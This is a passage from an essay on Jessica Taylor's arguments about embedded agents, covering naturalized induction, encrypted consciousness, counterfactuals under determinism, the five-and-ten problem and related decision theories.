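Taylor replied that the outsider has only a list of which grid cells are on at each step, and the list doesn't include creatures or their references. To find them, the outsider has to start with concepts she knows from her own life, such as "reference", try different ways of matching them to patterns of cells, and judge which fit best. Taylor added that she considers herself special only in the trivial sense that she is here and the creatures are not, and that they could say the same of themselves. If both sides then made a joint map, she would not expect it to treat anyone as special unless there were some important difference between them.

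This concession leaves little to disagree about. The commenter claims that the creatures need only the grid to think and refer, and Taylor says that someone who has only the grid doesn't yet know where they are. Both claims can be true. A less demanding physicalist could accept the joint map.

### Bridge rules

Researchers in agent foundations had already found a similar gap when they tried to design an ideal reasoner. The standard model is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no real computer could fully carry out. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a stream of data, and a program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and predicts with the rest.

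Rob Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* treats this as the standard example of Cartesian induction, named after Descartes's separation of mind from body. The reasoner receives data from the world but is not one of the things in it. It therefore cannot properly represent the possibility that an anvil will fall on its hardware and end the data for good, a difficulty known as the "anvil problem". Naturalized induction is the project of replacing this model with one in which the reasoner is a physical part of the world it learns about. Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) describes the task as using sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes)" the agent.

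Such a reasoner needs both a correct physical theory and a bridge rule, a statement that links the physical description to its observations. Suppose that a robot's camera shows a bright patch on the left, but the robot's best physical theory describes voltages in circuits and not patches. To test the theory against what it sees, the robot needs a rule such as "I see a bright patch on the left whenever this circuit has a high voltage." If an engineer rewires the camera, the rule has to change even though the laws of physics stay the same.

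Solomonoff induction implicitly contains something like a bridge rule. A program that simulates a whole universe from no particular standpoint will not predict the reasoner's data unless it also includes instructions for picking that data out of the simulation. If the simulation takes *L* bits and the instructions take *a*, the program's weight is 2^−(L+a), so each extra bit of instructions halves it.

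The problem in Taylor's essay shares a structure with naturalized induction, although the essay never uses that term. In both, someone has a physical description and needs a further statement to connect it with observations. The LessWrong page on naturalized induction also lists anthropics as a subproblem. But Bensinger wants a physicalist solution and treats the gap as engineering work still to be done, while Taylor takes it as a reason to doubt that physics is the right starting point.

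In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published one attempt at a solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2022). Their reasoner considers hypotheses about the physical world together with hypotheses about which computations that world is running, and looks for its own program among those computations. This replaces a separate bridge rule for each reasoner with a general mathematical account of when a physical world runs a computation. But even a correct account might be impossible to apply in practice, and Taylor has since based an argument on that possibility.

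### Encrypted minds

In October 2025 Taylor published *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Suppose I want a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning the numbers. I add a secret 1,000 to each and hand over 1,003 and 1,004. The stranger returns 2,007, and I subtract 2,000 to get 7. This toy scheme is easy to break, but serious schemes are much harder to break and allow any computation. Without the key, the inputs, the intermediate steps and the output all look like noise.

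Taylor assumes that a digital computer can be conscious, and then argues in steps:

1. If a company ran simulated workers under encryption and decrypted their output with a key it had on hand, the workers would still be conscious. Otherwise the company would get all the results of conscious work, perhaps including papers about consciousness, with no consciousness anywhere.
2. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference, and enough centimetres add up to a light year.
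3. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either, because a mind should not depend on a far-off event that cannot yet have affected it.

The result is a conscious mind that nobody can feasibly find by examining the computer. The mind knows what it is experiencing, but someone else could not work out what it is experiencing in any reasonable time, even with a quantum computer and the present position of every particle. This assumes that the encryption is secure, which Taylor noted nobody had proved.

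She states the problem with three sets: the possible states of physics *P*, of minds *M*, and of reality as a whole *R*, which may include more than physics. She assumes that each physical state comes with exactly one mental state, so there is a function *h* from *P* to *M*. The encrypted mind shows that no efficient procedure computes *h*. Taylor then asks whether anything efficiently computes the mental state from the whole of reality, and arrives at a trilemma:

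- **Mind exceeds reality.** Nothing does, so the mind knows things that even someone who knew everything real could not efficiently work out.
- **Reality computes more than physics.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than a quantum computer, as a Game of Life world can run on one of our machines.
- **Reality contains more information than physics.** Facts about minds, or other high-level facts, might be part of reality in their own right and not only implied by the particles.

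Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive and tentatively accepts that one of the other two is true. Either would make strict physicalism false.

The main objection is that Taylor confuses what physics determines with what someone can quickly calculate from it. A commenter gave the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how it looks to an observer, and although calculating this from the particles may be hopelessly difficult, nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that it isn't clear the rainbow is hard to compute in the relevant sense, and that if it is, the trilemma applies to rainbows too. She thinks efficiency matters because some process must be producing our experiences. When we see the result of a long computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume the computation happened somewhere.

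But in Taylor's example, the encrypted computer did run the mind step by step. The infeasible part is the search that an outsider without the key would have to do, and the mind doesn't need that search to have its experiences. Aaronson's waterfall test supports this. With the key, reading the mind's thoughts off the computer should take much less computation than thinking them, so the computer is doing the thinking. A short recipe for reading them exists even if nobody can find it. Taylor's assumption that the physical state fixes the mental state is close to what less demanding physicalists believe, although Chalmers accepts it and rejects physicalism. These physicalists can accept nearly all of her argument and say that some physical facts about minds are very hard to discover.

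## Whether anything could have gone otherwise in a determined world

Taylor's last puzzle is how talk of causes can make sense in a deterministic world. Someone who knew every physical fact, including the hard ones about minds, would still face it.

### Interventions and the demon

A falling barometer usually comes before a storm but doesn't cause it. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring on a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases his account of causation on interventions of this kind. His models consist of variables joined by arrows. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside the model and erasing the arrows leading into it. X causes Y if setting X in this way changes Y.

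Taylor argues that if things could not go otherwise, "X causes Y" would mean only "if X, then Y". Physicists need the stronger, causal claim because experiments are interventions. A physicist who drops a ball chooses the height, and her theory has to predict the result for every height she might choose.

But the physicist is also part of the world. Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence that knows the state of every particle, can calculate the entire future, including the height she will choose. For the demon, then, there is only one height she could choose. Taylor concludes that "coulds" exist from the experimenter's standpoint and not from the demon's, and she accepts that causation depends on standpoint. A physicalist who wants a description that doesn't depend on any standpoint has to explain the alternatives another way or give up causation.

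One possible source of alternatives is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The agent imagines intervening on her own action while the past stays the same. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws already imply what she will do, so the imagined intervention comes from outside physics. Taylor illustrates this problem with a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physical law. No violation ever happens, so the demon should make no difference to anyone's decisions. But an agent who imagines her alternatives as violations would have to expect any of them to end the universe.

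Wolfgang Schwarz describes the same difficulty in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. People tend to think that if they had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Under determinism, these thoughts seem incompatible. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2023 that a theory based on interventions can keep both, but Schwarz is not convinced.

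Researchers in agent foundations have also looked for alternatives in logic. An agent that knows its own source code can treat its action as the output of that code and ask what would follow if the output were different. Taylor calls this "logical causality" and thinks the phrase contradicts itself. What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. People can use logic to construct and check proofs, but they can't make 3+4 equal 8 to see what would follow.

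In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Taylor describes a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. To say that it could have taken action Y, the robot has to imagine a world in which A outputs Y, but no such world exists. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek raises a related problem for functional decision theory, which relies on claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. Its proponents admit that they have no satisfactory account of such claims. Kocurek argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold for artificial ones.

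The comparison with 3+4=8 is a little unfair. Someone who hasn't worked out whether 2,047 is prime can sensibly consider both possibilities, even though 2,047 is 23 × 89 and its being prime is just as impossible as 3+4=8. An agent that is still deciding what to do is usually in the same position about its own code, but Taylor's robot is not, because it has already run the program.

### Other ways to understand "could"

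A commenter told Taylor that counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if someone did something they may not do, are a problem mainly for people who accept determinism. If the laws leave the future open, things could go otherwise from every standpoint. Taylor conceded this, since Laplace's demon could not exist in such a world.

Taylor may have conceded more than she needed to. An engineer can build a computer from slightly unpredictable parts and still have its programs give the same output nearly every time. With such a computer, the robot would be just as puzzled about how it could have taken action Y. Chris Leong similarly says in *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* that quantum physics makes little difference to such problems because it only replaces determinism with fixed probabilities.

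Another commenter suggested that counterfactuals make sense only when one part of a system considers another part. A Game of Life grid has a single future, but a creature on the grid can reasonably ask what a neighbouring pattern would do if a glider, a small travelling pattern, hit it, because the creature is treating the neighbour as separate from itself and from whatever sends gliders. This answers the puzzle about ordinary causes quite well without requiring anything beyond the grid. It is less helpful when the creature asks about its own choice, because the creature is then considering itself. The commenter admitted some tension with decision theories based on logic.

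Leong answered that "could" has two senses, one logical and one counterfactual, and that nobody should expect them to agree just because they share a word. He applies the distinction in *Reference Post* to a student with an exam in a week. The student reasons that the result has been fixed since the beginning of time, so she may as well go to the beach. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed but her choice as open. If we look only at what actually happens, both are fixed, and the result is fixed partly because the choice is. If we add imagined alternatives to analyse the decision, she can either study and pass or go to the beach and fail.

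This refutes the student's argument, but it doesn't explain which imagined alternatives are the right ones, and Leong says he has no complete theory of that. His position is closer to Taylor's than it first appears, since he says that people construct the alternatives and she says that the alternatives exist relative to an agent. They still disagree about whether the agent's view is a useful addition to the physical description or the starting point.

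### Critical agentialism

Taylor starts with an agent that drops any conjecture that is incoherent or conflicts with what it observes, much as Karl Popper thought scientists should. Taylor defines consequences in terms of what the agent can do, and physics in terms of those consequences, which is the reverse of the order most decision theorists use.

Taylor begins with the statement "I will take action A". An agent can falsify this by doing something else, so the statement cannot be a law for that agent. The same is true of "I will take whatever action this program outputs", provided the agent can run the program first and then do the opposite.

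One commenter objected that, if determinism is true, an agent can only sometimes falsify such a prediction. That seems right. An agent that was always going to take action A never refutes the prediction that it will, and claiming that it could have assumes the freedom in question. Taylor openly takes a kind of free will as basic, so her argument shows what follows from that starting point but doesn't give a determinist a reason to adopt it.

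Next she defines causal claims by how an agent could test them. An agent can falsify "If the match is struck, it will light" only if it can strike the match and see what happens. Physical laws are tested the same way. Suppose the agent can choose the height from which an object falls, and a camera records the object's position every millisecond to the nearest millimetre. Constant gravity implies a definite series of recorded positions for each height, so the agent can refute the law by finding a height that gives a different series. With only this apparatus, the agent can test the law for objects dropped in front of the camera but not for the universe at large.

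Leong thought Taylor needed counterfactuals here but not agency, because a theory is falsifiable if some experimental result would refute it, whether or not anyone could really have run the experiment. Taylor replied that counterfactuals and agency seemed pretty much equivalent. They differ when nobody can intervene. If a theory implies that a volcano will produce ash when it erupts, an eruption without ash would refute it, even if nobody could set off the volcano. Taylor's account allows beliefs that an agent cannot test, but explains much less about what they mean.

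Taylor next considers an agent's hypothesis about its own body, "I effectively run on computer C", where C has a camera for input and a motor for output, and keeps a record the agent can consult. The hypothesis is false if, under some policy the agent could follow, the agent and C would at some time observe different things or act differently. An agent can believe this about several computers at once, which allows for exact copies.

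If the agent runs on C, and C is deterministic, the agent still cannot calculate what C will do at noon and then do something else, because it does its calculating on C. By the time it has worked through every step up to noon, noon has passed, and it can no longer contradict what C did. So this belief does not defeat itself in this way.

A faster computer outside might run a copy of C and announce the result early. But the announcement would then be one of C's inputs, so the faster computer would have to decide what to announce before it could calculate how C would respond. If C is built to do the opposite of whatever it hears, no announcement can be accurate. Taylor concludes that free will and determinism are compatible because of the limit on what an agent can know about its own future actions.

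The agent's action and C's action never compete as causes, though there might seem to be too many causes because both actions change the world. To separate them, the agent would have to override C, for example by rewiring it in advance. The decision to rewire would then determine what C does at noon, and the agent's decision at noon would have no effect on C.

A determinist can accept nearly all of this and say that Taylor has explained why agents feel free. One critic made this objection, comparing her to someone who feels like a million dollars and concludes that he is a millionaire. Taylor answered that the outsider's view doesn't override the agent's, any more than one observer's measurement of speed overrides another's in relativity. She added that it was not determined that she would write her post until she wrote it.

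The critic replied that relativity doesn't make everything relative, and that determinism means the future is fixed at every time, even before anybody knows it. Taylor admitted that "determined" was confusing and that "already happened" would have been clearer. But every determinist accepts that events can happen later than now. Her argument shows that an agent can consistently treat its options as open, but not that they are open.

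Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* Taylor admires, requires less for choice than she does. He holds that a machine makes choices if its actions connect with its goals as means to ends, even though everything it does is "inalterably determined once the system starts up". For example, a chess program rejects a move because it calculates that the move would lose, and we can sensibly ask whether it would have won by playing something else. On this view, choice is a pattern that an outside observer can find in a determined world. Taylor treats the agent's own point of view as basic and rejects the phrase "inalterably determined". She doesn't expect to disagree with Drescher about the result of any experiment.

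Drescher's view has the advantage that a physicalist can use it without changing anything about physics. But it still relies on questions about what would have happened if the machine had acted differently. The chess program can easily compute the answers because the board is separate from the program.

### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant explain what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she acts on. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen and look for the presses that give the best score, without ever having to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and her decision is one of the facts about it. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what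 it means for her to choose the best one.

In the main example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it knows its own code, it may know which bill it will take. The probability of any result given that it takes the other bill is then undefined. A conditional probability is the probability of the action and result together divided by the probability of the action, and for an action the agent is certain not to take, that is 0/0.

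An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of sentences that state how much money it gets from each action. If it proves a sentence in which taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. If the search ends without such a proof, it takes the $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
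2. Then *P* is true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 is true because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a sentence, it can prove the sentence.
5. So *P* is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

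The agent avoids the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would be worthless. What it proved is true, but only because it avoids the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a result a spurious proof.

Making an agent uncertain about what it will do often doesn't help it judge the alternatives. An agent might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can assign a probability to going right, but it associates going right with being broken, which is a bad reason for going left. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally works better, but can also mislead. A security guard might profit from stealing as a rare, random experiment, yet stealing regularly could still be a terrible policy, because an employer who can judge character would never hire a habitual thief.

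Leong thought the five-and-ten problem was a quirk of systems that use a logical "if" instead of a counterfactual one, and that most other systems would avoid it. He is probably right about the spurious proof, but Demski and Garrabrant address a more general problem. They point out that anyone who describes the problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. They also consider the suggestion that agents simply invent their counterfactuals, and reply that this doesn't explain what people do when they decide that reliably gets them the $10.

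### Taylor's decision theory and its revisions

Under Taylor's proposal, subjective implication decision theory, an agent works out what its beliefs imply about each available action and chooses the one with the best result. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that if it selects the $10, then C selects the $10, and that if C selects the $10, the bill will soon be in hand. Together these beliefs imply that selecting the $10 yields $10. The same reasoning gives $5 for the other bill, so the agent takes the $10.

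The theory differs from causal decision theory when the agent has a twin, an identical computer facing the same choice. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if the twin cooperates, plus 1 point if the agent itself defects. An agent following causal decision theory considers changing its own action while the twin's stays the same, so it defects for the extra point. Taylor's agent believes that both computers will do whatever it does, so it compares 10 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

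Taylor later added a note conceding that the theory is open to spurious proofs by default. Her remedy was a known trick called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. An agent that proves only true statements can therefore never find such a proof, which blocks the argument that led to the $5. The safeguard is odd, and her simple derivation of the $10 doesn't work without something like it.

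When a commenter asked how the theory differed from evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, Taylor agreed that they seemed quite similar. She also said that her agent would pay in a case called XOR blackmail. In the usual version, a reliable predictor writes to a homeowner that either her house has termites or she will pay the predictor $1,000, but not both. Paying would be good news about the termites but wouldn't remove any. Many people regard paying as a mistake, so the theory's similarity to evidential decision theory is a drawback.

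Taylor has changed her mind about some of this more than once. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* she describes her earlier view, counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In that view, an agent that is deciding just doesn't know which action it will take. That makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, since the two know different things.

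Taylor had therefore come to prefer the idea that an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken action Y, its code would have been something other than A, and it would have seen that other code when it looked. This avoids having to imagine A producing the wrong output. A commenter worried that a world in which a well-trained agent has different code might differ in other ways too. An agent that has learned that the left path yields 10 and the right path 5 might conclude that any world where it goes right is strange, and that the right path there probably yields 100. Taylor answered that it is stranger still to imagine the same code choosing badly, but she later said that the idea worked less well than she had thought.

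Her next attempt used linear logic, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains, treats formulas as resources. Ordinary logic lets one use a premise any number of times, whereas using a resource in linear logic consumes it, as buying a candy bar uses up a dollar. Taylor represents the start of the five-and-ten problem as a resource that the agent can turn into $5 or $10, but not both. The agent receives a token only after acting, and from that token it can infer what its source code outputs. The logic therefore contains no fact about what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill, although the rules permit the agent to construct either plan beforehand. This made her more confident in counterfactual nonrealism.

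The formalism expresses Taylor's view more exactly than the earlier posts do. But one reader did not see what it added, since it blocks spurious proofs by a method researchers already knew. Taylor said that it avoids an infinite search for proofs and handles multi-step decisions more elegantly. She has since described the original agential account as "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places", and values it partly because it led to more specific work such as this formalism.

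In 2025 other researchers proposed a view they call subjective naturalism, which also builds decision theory around what the agent takes to be possible. They require that an agent be able to have beliefs about its own actions and never have to rank events it considers impossible. Leonard Savage's classic framework meets neither requirement. It assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions, and it counts any assignment of consequences to states of the world as an act, so an agent must rank even an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

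The researchers prefer a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which treats "it will rain" and "I will take the $10" as propositions of the same kind. A proposition's value is a ratio with its probability as the denominator, and propositions with zero probability are left out, so 0/0 never arises. Taylor, by contrast, begins with the actions the agent can take, whatever anyone predicts. Under subjective naturalism, an agent already certain of taking the $5 would have no alternative to compare it with and would not discover its mistake. The researchers say they haven't solved every problem of embedded agency, and one of them thinks the framework still needs an account of how an agent comes to see something as under its control.
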